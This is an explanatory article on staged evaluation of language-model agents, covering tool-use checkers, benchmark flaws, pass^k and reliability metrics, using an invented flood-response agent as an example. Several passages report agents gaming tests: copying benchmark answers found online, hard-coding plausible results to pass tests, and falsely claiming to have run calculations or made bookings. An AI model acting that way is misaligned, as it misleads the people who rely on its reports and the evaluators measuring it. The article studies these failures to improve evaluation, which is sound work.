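# Staged evaluation of language-model agents before high-stakes judgement tasks

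## What staged evaluation is and why agents are tested this way

Staged evaluation tests a system in a planned series of steps. The system must do well enough at each step to go on to the next, and the later steps usually cost more or put more at risk. In drug development, for example, a compound goes from the laboratory to small trials in people, then to large randomised trials, then to surveillance once doctors prescribe it. From the 1970s radiologists and others adapted the idea to scans and laboratory tests, and Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt (2009), in *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests*, found 19 such schemes published between 1978 and 2007. In 2026 several research groups proposed something similar for language-model agents, mostly for work that ends in a decision with no answer key, such as a treatment plan or a disaster damage assessment.

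### Terms and an example

An *agent* is a language model, together with the software around it, that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools. The definition includes the software because it affects the results. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed twelve published tests of agents for satellite and map data. In one of them, the same model, GPT-4o-mini, scored from about 25% to 45% depending on the software and tools around it. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system, including its prompts and the limits its operators place on it.

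A *tool call* is a single request the agent makes to a program, a database or another model, including the inputs (arguments) it supplies. A *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's steps on one task: the tool calls, what they returned and the final answer.

In an invented example, a river bursts its banks overnight and an emergency service gives an agent four jobs. The agent fetches satellite images of the valley from before and after the flood, computes the flooded area in square kilometres, drafts a map of the damage, and advises the duty coordinator where to send rescue teams first.

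Fetching the scenes and computing the area are *verifiable tasks*, meaning that a program can mark the result right or wrong against a known answer or end state. For the scenes, the program checks the coordinates, date and cloud cover. For the area, it allows a tolerance, say 5% either side of a figure from a surveyed flood outline. The program grades the result itself, regardless of what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a seat when no reservation exists in the database.

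The advice on rescue teams is a *judgement task*, meaning that it has no answer key and competent experts who weigh the evidence may reasonably disagree. One coordinator might send the first boat to a cut-off care home, and another to a street where people are already on their roofs. Anthropic's engineers advise test-writers to refine any task on which two experts would not independently reach the same verdict. That is sound for scene-fetching, but for the rescue advice it would remove the cases where experts disagree, and the service wants to know how the agent handles those.

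The damage map falls in between. There is no single right map, but evaluators can score one against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, such as whether the map distinguishes flooded houses from destroyed ones and whether it gives the date of its imagery.

The *reference standard* is whatever evaluators compare the agent's work with. For the flood agent, it might be a catalogue entry, an analyst's map, a panel's verdict or, weeks later, a list of where people had been stranded. A *stage* is one step in the planned series of evaluations, and a *gate* is the condition the agent must meet to move to the next stage. For example, the service might require the agent to return the right scene for at least 98 of 100 requests.

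### Two orders of stages

Writers on the subject put stages in order in two different ways and often run them together.

Evaluation can be staged by how the work is graded or by what an agent's errors could harm. In the first kind, a program marks the work, then a person or a model scores it against a rubric, and then experts judge it. In the second, the agent starts in a test environment, moves to past cases whose outcomes it can't affect, and only then handles live ones.

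*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Google, separates phases of evaluation from methods of grading better than most. It divides the life of a health AI system into base model development, product development and monitoring after release. It uses all three kinds of grading in each phase: closed questions with fixed answers, model graders (language models that score another model's work) and expert review. The three may run one after another or side by side. The paper rates closed questions highest and expert review lowest for repeatability and scale, and reverses that ranking for realism.

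Other schemes base their stages on exposure alone. Angelidis and colleagues propose that satellite agents for crisis work move from curated tests to archived emergencies, then to live events with none of their output released, and only then to supervised use. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar path for hospitals in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*.

The mixing is easiest to see in surveys. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems (2026)*, a survey of medical agents, has three levels of "increasing autonomy and clinical realism", and its top level includes both real and simulated patient-record systems. The two may be equally hard for the agent, but an error in a simulator cannot reach a patient. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models (2026)* orders its levels by how much of the job a test covers, from correct tool use through task completion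 to interaction. That is a reasonable way to sort a literature, but it doesn't specify who did the grading or what was at stake.

Crossing the two orders gives a grid, and the flood agent could face a test in any of its cells.

| | Test environment | Past flood | Live flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Fetch a named scene from a fixed catalogue | Fetch the scene that analysts used at the time | Check the date and coverage of each scene as it arrives |
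| Rubric | Score a damage map of an invented town | Score a map drawn from the archived imagery | Score a draft map that no rescue team sees |
| Expert | Panel rates advice for an invented flood | Panel rates advice based only on what was known that night | Coordinator reviews the advice before any team moves |

Suppose a panel of experienced coordinators has read the agent's advice on thirty invented floods and approved nearly all of it. The agent has reached the last stage when stages are ordered by how the work is graded, but it has never dealt with a satellite that passed over six hours late. Now suppose instead that the service uses the agent in every live flood, but only to fetch scenes, which a program checks and analysts then use. This agent is far along when stages are ordered by exposure to live work, but nobody has assessed its judgement. Either developer could truthfully report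 that the agent had "passed stage three", so a buyer needs to ask which order the stages followed.

How much the agent may do on its own is a separate question. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, treat this autonomy as a permission that expands as evidence accumulates.

### Staged programmes and staged graders

"Staged" is also used for something much smaller, the grading of a single trajectory. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from IBM with over 8,000 callable tools in 62 subject areas, where each trajectory is graded in what the paper calls a waterfall. A program first reruns the agent's tool calls and checks whether the results contain all the information needed for the known answer. A model grader settles unclear cases. Only trajectories that pass go on to a model grader that checks whether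 the final answer is supported by the tool results and agrees with the known answer. For tasks that restrict which sources the agent may use, a program also checks that the agent followed those rules. Grading in this way is meant to trace each failure to the earliest point where something went wrong.

All of this happens inside one test, in the same sealed environment, and the stakes are no higher at the last check than at the first. In the kind of programme Xu and colleagues describe, by contrast, each component is first validated separately. The system then runs silently in the hospital without affecting care. Next, clinicians use it in a prospective study while keeping the final say, and monitoring follows. Each move to a new phase needs acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named people responsible and a way to roll the system back.

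A staged grader also differs from a programme in that it passes or fails a single trajectory rather than the agent. An agent can fail the waterfall's first check on one task in twenty and still move to the next stage of the programme, if the gate allows that many failures. An agent that passes every check on every task has done well at one stage of a programme, probably an early one.

### Why checkable work comes first

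The reasons for starting with verifiable tasks are mostly practical, and the first is cost. Anthropic's engineers describe code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, and human graders as expensive and slow. A program could check thousands of scene requests overnight, while a panel of busy coordinators would need days to review a few dozen rescue plans. Lijmer and colleagues give the general rule that researchers should pay for elaborate studies only when cheaper ones have produced enough evidence to justify them. They add that moving gradually from small studies to larger ones may also protect volunteers and patients. That is a reason to expose people to an agent gradually, but it has little bearing on who should do the grading, since a panel reading about an invented flood puts nobody at risk.

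Automated grading also makes it practical to repeat tasks, which is useful because an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next. Measures such as pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, need many runs of each task. Human graders add variation of their own. According to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, two physicians commonly diverge by 30–40% or more when they rate the same work. If a panel's score rises a little after a developer changes the agent, the agent may have improved or the panel may have graded more leniently. A program that applies a fixed rule would grade both versions by the same standard.

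Staged evaluation also helps developers trace poor advice to its cause, so they know what to fix. If an agent sends boats to the wrong district, it may have fetched last week's scene, passed the wrong layer to the tool that measures water, or had all the facts and weighed them badly. The panel would mark the advice as poor in each case, but checking each tool call would distinguish between these errors. Angelidis and colleagues report an analysis of this kind for DORA, a test built on disaster imagery. They attribute 56.3% of errors to the way agents chained their tools together, 20.3% to misreading damage and 14.8% to using the wrong type of sensor.

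Checks on an agent's steps can be too strict, though. Anthropic's engineers warn against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Naik and colleagues avoid this by comparing only what the calls returned.

### The inference behind the order

Cost and convenience would justify starting anywhere cheap. The claim that tool use in particular should come first rests on an argument, which goes like this:

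1. Sound judgement needs correct evidence.
2. An agent gets correct evidence only through correct tool use.
3. So an agent that uses its tools badly cannot judge soundly.
4. Tool use is cheaper to test than judgement.
5. So evaluators should test tool use first, and hold back the agents that fail.

Staged evaluation predates language-model agents. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, set out six levels for assessing the value of a scan, from the technical quality of the image to costs and benefits for society. They wrote that success at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. The *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adapts those levels for AI and concludes that without technical efficacy there is no point in evaluating the higher levels.

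If sound judgement requires correct tool use, failure at tool use is enough reason to stop an agent, but success is not enough reason to promote one, because its judgement may still be poor. The flood agent could fetch the right scene, correctly measure 14 square kilometres of water, and still give useless advice by sending every boat to the largest flooded zone, which happens to be farmland.

Published figures support this. On ThinkGeo, another of the satellite tests that Angelidis and colleagues re-analysed, GPT-4o used its tools correctly on 67.7% of steps but answered only 9.8% of the questions on optical images correctly. But some of that gap may come from errors accumulating over several steps. If errors were independent, a model that got 67.7% of steps right would get six in a row right only about 10% of the time, so the low score need not mean that GPT-4o reasoned badly from good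 evidence. DORA is a clearer case, because even an expert's sequence of tool calls led to the right answer only 80.5% of the time, as the image-reading tools also make mistakes. Models newer than GPT-4o would score higher, but improving the model does not correct errors in the tools.

Whether tool use is necessary depends on what "sound" means in the first premise, that sound judgement needs correct evidence. The premise holds if a sound judgement must be supported by evidence, but fails if it only has to be correct, because an agent can reach the right answer without correct evidence. On Earth-Bench, a multiple-choice test in the same collection, LLaMA-4 chose the right answer 44.9% of the time while supplying correct tool inputs only 1.3% of the time. Models with no tools reached about 37%, since guessing and general knowledge both help on multiple-choice questions. Similarly, an agent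 that has looked at the wrong scene may still be right to send boats to the low ground by the river. A coordinator might reasonably not want to rely on such an agent, since the next flood may come from a failed dam uphill.

MapEval, a test in which agents answer questions about places, provides better evidence that answers depend on tool use. All eleven agents scored lower when they had to fetch background facts through map tools than when testers gave them the same facts, by 16.5 percentage points on average. But the comparison also shows a gap in the argument for testing in sequence, because testers who can give an agent correct evidence can examine its judgement before it uses tools well. The emergency service could give the agent vetted scenes and a surveyed flood outline, then ask a panel to assess only its advice.

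Lijmer and colleagues raise a similar objection in medicine. They argue that studies of a test's accuracy are "neither sufficient nor always necessary" for showing that patients do better. They also point out that Fryback and Thornbury offered a way to classify evidence and never proposed that researchers work through the levels in order. I think the objection is logically correct but the economic case for staging still holds, because a service that can pay for only one panel should not use it on an agent that retrieves data for the wrong valley.

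Early stages are still necessary when later ones follow. *AI Sandboxes (2026)*, on tests of AI in physical systems, gives the example of a field trial that cannot recover a software timing fault nobody logged. Lijmer and colleagues expect evaluation to run in cycles for a similar reason, with researchers returning to an earlier step when something unforeseen happens. For the flood agent, the unforeseen event could be as ordinary as a satellite operator renaming its image layers, after which the service would have to test scene-fetching again.

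## Tests of tool use with known answers

A verifiable task has a request, a set of tools, a starting state and an expected outcome. The test software logs what the agent does, and a checker returns a pass or a fail. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of such tests, counts a verdict as sound when it matches that of an expert who has read the whole trajectory. A checker can be wrong by failing good work or by passing bad work, and passing bad work is usually the more serious error when an agent is being evaluated for high-stakes decisions.

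### What a program can score in a tool call

Suppose the duty coordinator asks the flood agent how much of the valley was under water on Tuesday morning. A program can score whether the agent called a tool when it needed one, chose the right tool, supplied the right arguments, read the result correctly, and recovered if a call failed.

Agents sometimes skip tools they need. According to *Inside VAKRA* (2026), an IBM blog post about the VAKRA test, the model GPT-OSS-120B tended to answer from memory when a question needed a single document search. The post suggests this was because most of these questions were about things with Wikipedia entries. The training method in *ParaAgent* (2026) discourages the habit by deducting half a point when an agent answers an information-seeking task without any evidence from tools. Agents also make calls they don't need. For example, a coordinator who asks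 how many hectares are in a square kilometre should get an answer without a satellite query.

For the choice of tool, evaluators usually compare the set of tools the agent called with a reference set. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, uses the standard definitions:

- Precision = tools in both sets ÷ tools the agent called
- Recall = tools in both sets ÷ tools in the reference set
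- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference set for the flood question has four tools, which search for scenes, check cloud cover, crop the image to the valley and measure water. The agent searches for scenes, measures water and fetches a weather forecast. Two of its three tools are in the reference set, so its precision is 67%. It used two of the four reference tools, so its recall is 50%. F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 ÷ 1.17, or about 57%.

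An agent with 50% precision and 67% recall would also score 57%, but with different mistakes. Low precision means the agent makes unnecessary calls, which waste time and money. Low recall means it misses steps, and here the agent may have measured cloud shadow as water. The emergency service should therefore ask for precision and recall as well as F1.

Because these measures compare sets, they ignore the order of the calls and any repeats. *FinMCP-Bench* adds a stricter score, the exact match rate, which requires the agent's arrangement of tools to be identical to the reference. Its developers score tool use because requests for financial advice have no standard answer. A high F1 on that test therefore means the agent used the expected tools, but its advice could still be bad.

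An agent can also choose the right tool but give it the wrong arguments. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) scores arguments separately by breaking each call into triples of tool name, argument name and argument value. If the flood agent asks the water tool to measure the right valley on the wrong date, one of its two triples matches the correct call, so it scores 100% for tool choice and 50% for arguments.

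The checker scores how well the agent reads results by comparing its final answer with the tool's output. An agent that receives "14 square kilometres" and reports 14 hectares has called the tool correctly but misread the result.

Recovery matters because failed tool calls are common. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and searched many of the logs for patterns. On two benchmarks, one on scientific programming and one on reproducing published research, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they solved the task. Runs in which the agent fixed an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This correlation may arise partly because errors are easier to fix on easier tasks. A checker that rejected every run containing an error would have rejected nearly all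 the successful runs on those two benchmarks.

### Three ways of marking a run

Evaluators also need a rule for deciding whether the run as a whole succeeded. They can compare the agent's calls with a reference sequence, compare the information the calls returned with what was expected, or check the environment's final state.

Matching a reference sequence is the simplest check, but it rejects more valid work than the others. In an example from *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026), the reference solution is a single call that adds 20 units to a tank. An agent that adds 10 units twice gets the same result but fails a strict match. A checker that only looks for the reference call somewhere in the log would pass an agent that adds 20 units and then another 10, even though the tank ends with the wrong amount. *EnvFactory* (2026) also notes that agents can often make independent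 lookups in any order, and that an argument such as the maximum number of results can vary without making the run worse.

Comparing the information retrieved avoids most of this, because the agent can take any route to the same facts. The method can still reject a correct shortcut. In a sample log that Naik and colleagues publish with VAKRA, the agent works out how many teams played in the 2018 hockey playoffs by fetching the list of teams and counting them. If another tool returned the number 16 directly, an agent could answer correctly without retrieving the list. A checker that requires every item in the reference would reject that run, unless a second grader overruled it.

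Checking the final state suits tasks in which the agent changes something, such as a booking or a calendar entry. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes how this works in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. A run passes if its final state is equivalent to the one the reference calls would produce, regardless of the steps the agent took. A stricter definition of "equivalent" can reject more valid work. The Korean benchmark compares digital fingerprints of the two states, so a run fails if the stored data differ at all. If the stored state included the wording of a reminder, "Ring Anna at 3" would fail against "Call Anna, 3 pm". *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by defining a set of acceptable final states for each task.

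| What the checker compares | Valid work it may reject | Bad work it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a reference sequence | The same result through other calls, or the same calls in another order | The right call followed by one that spoils the result |
| Information the calls returned | A shortcut that skips facts in the reference | All the right lookups plus a harmful extra action |
| Final state of the environment | A different end state that would also be acceptable | An answer invented without any lookup, where the task changes nothing |

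The bottom right-hand cell is a problem for the flood agent because measuring water changes nothing in a database. An agent that made up a figure would leave the same final state as one that took the measurement. For fetching and measuring, the service should compare the information retrieved with the known answer, and if the agent also updates the duty roster, the service should check the roster.

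Some developers combine the methods. *EnvFactory* rewards agents in training for a weighted mix of matching calls and matching final state, minus a penalty for long sequences. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) specifies the expected final state and the expected behaviour towards the user, and a model grader checks both. Each combination catches some errors that a single method misses, but a mixed score is harder to interpret. A score of 0.7 from *EnvFactory*'s formula could mean that the agent reached the correct final state through unexpected calls, or that it made mostly the expected calls but left a flawed final state.

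### VAKRA as a worked example

In VAKRA, Naik and colleagues grade runs by the information they retrieved, using a waterfall of checks. The checks cover tool responses first, then the final answer, then policy, meaning the rules about sources. In one sample task, the rule "Do not use documents to answer questions related to movies" makes the question unanswerable, so the correct response is to state that no relevant tool call exists. A run that uses a forbidden source fails even if its answer is right.

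The project's other publications order the checks differently. *Inside VAKRA*, a blog post from April 2026, and the scoring page of Naik and colleagues both put the policy check first. If a run has to pass every check, the order doesn't affect the total score, but it does affect the diagnosis. A run that used a forbidden source and also missed some of the data counts as a policy failure in the blog post's order and as a retrieval failure in the paper's.

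The scoring page also has a looser rule for runs whose tool responses do not match exactly. A model grader compares the final answer with the known one, and acceptable answers are then checked against the tool outputs. A run with incomplete evidence could pass under this rule, so two VAKRA scores are comparable only if the same version of the grader produced them.

For their error analysis, Naik and colleagues also split the work into finer steps and recorded how many runs were still correct after each. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, did as follows on three kinds of interface:

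| Still correct after | Ready-made tools | Specialised tools | General tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools | 92.8% | 60.7% | 86.6% |
| Naming arguments | 92.6% | 60.1% | 83.3% |
| Filling in values | 81.8% | 58.8% | 64.1% |
| Giving a correct, supported answer | 70.4% | 51.0% | 50.0% |

With the ready-made tools, one call completes most of the task, but the agent has to find the right tool among 116 on average. The specialised set has 26 narrow tools, and the general set has nine flexible ones with many arguments. Tasks take about four calls with either of these two sets.

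The final scores for the specialised and general tools are almost the same, but a developer would need to fix different things. With specialised tools, GPT-5.5 lost 39 points by choosing the wrong tool and very few through wrong argument values. With general tools, it usually chose well but lost 19 points on argument values. The results for the ready-made tools show why it is useful to score the reading step separately. Gemini 3 Flash filled in its arguments as accurately as GPT-5.5, with 81.8% of its runs still correct at that point, but only 60.3% ended in a correct answer. It lost ten more points than GPT-5.5, all in reading the results. When GPT-5.5 failed at this step, it misread or cut short the tool's output in 38% of cases, and in the other 62% it added information that was in neither the question nor the output.

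Naik and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly at language-based reasoning, such as working out which customer or place a name refers to, rather than at the mechanics of calling tools. This conclusion fits the results for the ready-made tools well, but it fits the results for the specialised tools only if choosing a tool counts as language-based reasoning, because most runs with those tools failed at that step.

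Scores fell when tasks needed several linked steps. GPT-5.5 solved 52.4% of the tasks that chained ready-made tools and 26.0% of those that could also draw on documents, for an overall score of 50.1%. Gemini 3 Flash had the second-highest overall score among the models tested on everything, at 38.7%. In a chain, the agent has to pick a value out of one response and pass it to the next tool, and GPT-5.5 did this correctly in about 60% of cases.

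The ranking of models also changed with the interface. IBM's small Granite model beat the much larger GLM-5.1 on ready-made tools, 50.0% to 47.5%, but trailed it by 13 percentage points on general tools. An emergency service should therefore be wary of choosing a model by its score on tools other than the service's own. All these figures come from one simple control loop with no built-in planner, and better software around the model might raise them.

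### When the checker is wrong

An agent may fail a test question because the question itself is flawed. Naik and colleagues had three people rate a sample of 60 of VAKRA's multi-step questions, which a language model had helped to write, and 13% fell below the quality threshold.

The problem can be much bigger, even in a test that many developers rely on. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents write code for features taken from the history of real software projects and hidden tests check whether the code works. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect, and OpenAI reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first review, investigator agents examined each task several times and a researcher then made the final judgement. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. The first review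 found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the whole set) and the second found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so any faults among the other 445 would add to the total.

Some sound work failed because the tests demanded implementation details that the instructions never mentioned. Other sound work failed because the instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced. Some instructions were also misleading and pointed agents towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. This last fault is more worrying for staged evaluation than the others because it produces false passes. The engineers named it as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the investigator agents did so in only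 4.1%.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If these faults leave about 70% of the tasks sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes may be good work that happened to satisfy a flawed test, but a buyer can't tell which from the score.

Agents can also pass a sound test in a way the designers didn't intend. Kapoor and colleagues looked for this with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for a described behaviour. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. Other agents on the same test guessed from common patterns instead of searching. On the two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into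 their code to pass the tests. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which shows how often the flags were right but not how many shortcuts the search missed, so agents could have found the AssistantBench answers online in more than eight cases.

The researchers also found a fault in the software around one agent when they read the logs. The agent, which was supplied with τ-bench, had real test questions among the worked examples in its prompt. The researchers noticed this only after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results.

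A pass-or-fail score can hide how harmful a failure was. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. They found agents booking flights with the wrong card. If the flood agent reported "no cloud-free scene available" or confidently presented a map of the wrong valley, either would count as a failure, but only the map could send a boat to the wrong place. The service should record the kind of failure as well as the number of failures.

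The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones will make fewer plain errors. They may still take shortcuts, though, because an agent that is better at searching the web is also better at finding a published answer key.

### Should the method count as well as the answer?

Findings like these support the argument by Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, that scoring only outcomes can hide skipped steps, outdated facts recalled from memory and tool use that never happened. An agent might take an answer from a picture's caption without examining the picture, or pretend to have run code, and still get full marks if the answer is right. In medicine or law, though, users rely on the work behind the answer, and an agent that got a test question right by luck can't be relied on to get the next case right.

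Their remedy is a compliance checklist written alongside each question. A model grader reads the full trajectory and answers yes or no to items such as whether the agent looked up the race calendar. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and a weighted version gives riskier omissions more weight.

Gritta and colleagues tried this on 15 questions from GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, and on five new questions whose answers could not have leaked online. One of the new questions asks for the total points won by Formula 1 drivers over 28 in a particular race. The agent using o3-mini did not check the calendar, made up the next race and falsely reported running the final calculation. It scored 25 out of 100 for compliance and got the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 answered correctly and scored 84, losing points because it added the numbers itself instead of running code.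 GPT-4.1-mini had the highest score, 97, but got the answer wrong because it misidentified some drivers.

o3-mini answered six of the 15 GAIA questions correctly and GPT-4.1-mini answered five. Their weighted compliance scores were 44 and 70, respectively. The study is small and its models are old, but it shows that two agents with similar accuracy can work very differently. It didn't test live use, so it doesn't show that the more compliant agent would do better there.

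The main objection is that a task can be done in many valid ways, and a checklist may record only the way its author would have done it. Anthropic's engineers make this point against fixed sequences of tool calls. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) likewise instructs its model grader to "evaluate task completion, not exact imitation of the reference trajectory". The objection has force in the case of GPT-4.1, which lost points for adding up a handful of numbers without a calculator, though its answer was correct and many people would have done the same. Gritta and colleagues reply that using the calculator was mandatory, whether or not it should have been. This is a fair reply if an organisation has such a rule, as a hospital might for drug doses. Otherwise the score mostly reflects the preferences of whoever wrote the checklist.

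However, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gritta and colleagues want checklists to allow flexible paths, and most of their items accept any of several tools. The graders in *Choosing Before Acting* must still penalise missing steps and unsupported conclusions. Both sides could accept a rule that agents may take any path if the log contains the evidence for their answer. *ParaAgent* uses a similar rule in training. An agent can't earn the full reward if its tool calls are correct but its answer is wrong, or if its answer is plausible but has no tool evidence.

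Under such a rule, invented tool use is always a failure, because no valid route includes a calculation that the agent only claimed to run. A program can catch it fairly easily by comparing the agent's claims about its tools with the calls in the log. Skipped steps are harder to catch, because someone has to decide which steps matter. For the flood agent, the service might require a check of the image date and allow the other steps in any order.

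Scoring the method also helps when agents later give advice. During a live flood, nobody yet knows the correct answer, but the agent's log is available from the start. If the service has already learned from test cases which steps go with good results, it can look for those steps in the log.

### Scores in 2026 and what a pass means

By mid-2026 some of the tests discussed here left much more room for improvement than others. The best overall score on VAKRA was 50.1% in the August paper. *STAGE-Claw*, published in June, has 40 tasks that involve real email, calendar, file and reminder applications. Claude Opus 4.7 led with an average of 77.1 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 at about 69. Liang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could and ran each task once, so these scores probably understate what the models can do. In 95.4% of failed runs,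 the agent had omitted a change to one of the applications, left it incomplete or misdirected it.

SWE-Bench Pro is effectively saturated. The top score is 80.3% and about 30% of the tasks are broken, so further gains could come as easily from fitting the faulty tests as from writing better code. Models released since these scores came out will have narrowed the gap on the other two benchmarks.

A saturated test can still screen out weak agents. If nearly every current agent can fetch a named scene from a catalogue, one that can't has a problem worth finding before a panel spends a day assessing its advice. But the test can't help a buyer choose between two agents that both pass.

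Suppose the flood agent returns the right scene for 98 of 100 requests and its area figures fall within the 5% tolerance. The service can say that this model, with this software and these tools, completed this proportion of tasks of this kind in a test environment. It should also say how the checker judged success. If the checker compared only final answers, the claim covers only results, and the service needs to read a sample of the successful logs before it describes how the agent reached them. A single run of each task also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at it again.

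The service cannot yet say that the agent "can assess floods". It has evidence that the agent finds the right picture and measures the water in it, but no evidence about how the agent would prioritise rescues, such as whether it would send the first boat to the care home.

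## Repeated runs, disturbed conditions and questions that cannot be answered

An agent can fail a task it solved before, even if nothing about the task has changed. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and small numerical differences in the hardware remain even when developers turn that randomness off. One early difference, such as another search term, can change the rest of the run.

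*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs, using 60,000 trajectories on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of coding tasks. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. Scores on single tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

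*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results for an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model that attempted each of 87 tasks five times. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. In a single run, some of the other 12 would have counted as solved, and the score would not have distinguished them from the tasks the agent passed every time.

### The chance of succeeding every time

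To estimate pass^k, the probability that k independent runs all succeed, an evaluator runs the task n times, counts the successes, c, and calculates:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate is therefore the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes.

Suppose the flood agent measures the same flooded area five times and gets it right four times. Its accuracy is 80%. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and four of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%.

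Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%. This overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The counting formula is unbiased but very rough for a single task. With five runs, it can only give 0%, 10%, 40% or 100%, so evaluators average it over many tasks.

A more flattering measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Its estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k). For the flood agent, any three of the five runs include a success, so pass@3 is 100%. The two measures can differ widely. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has a pass@8 of 100% and a pass^8 of 2.2%.

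Pass@k is a fair measure when there is a way to identify a good run. A program can check the date and coordinates of a satellite scene, so the flood agent can try again until it fetches the right one. But a coordinator who receives one estimate of the flooded area cannot tell whether it came from a good run, so pass^k is the better measure for that work.

Pass^k also distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose two agents each solve 80% of 100 tasks on average. The first solves the same 80 tasks every time, so its pass^3 is 80%. The second has an 80% chance of solving each task, so its pass^3 is about 51%. The emergency service could give analysts the 20 tasks that the first agent always fails, but it couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail.

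Real models also differ in how consistently they pass tasks. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times on each of 199 office and consultation tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 82.9% of the tasks at least once, but Claude passed 67.8% on all three runs and Gemini only 57.8%.

### Four dimensions of reliability

The broadest study of the subject is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then defined twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

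The study tested agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research questions that require web browsing, files and code. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and the study used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the models' randomness turned off where possible.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, gives the scores. All the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

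| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Types of action | Runs use a similar mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Runs take their actions in a similar order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Runs cost about the same time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
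| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when requests are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier-based score | Confidence is close to the actual outcomes | 0.43–0.84 |
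| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | Violations are mild when they happen | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task run five times scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the consistency figures in the study's preprint are too low.

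An agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1 for outcome consistency on that task. The least accurate of the 15 agents solved 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55. Rewarding consistent failure makes some sense, because a service can plan around an agent that always fails at the same things. But a buyer should read the score alongside the agent's accuracy, or use pass^k, which an agent can't raise by failing.

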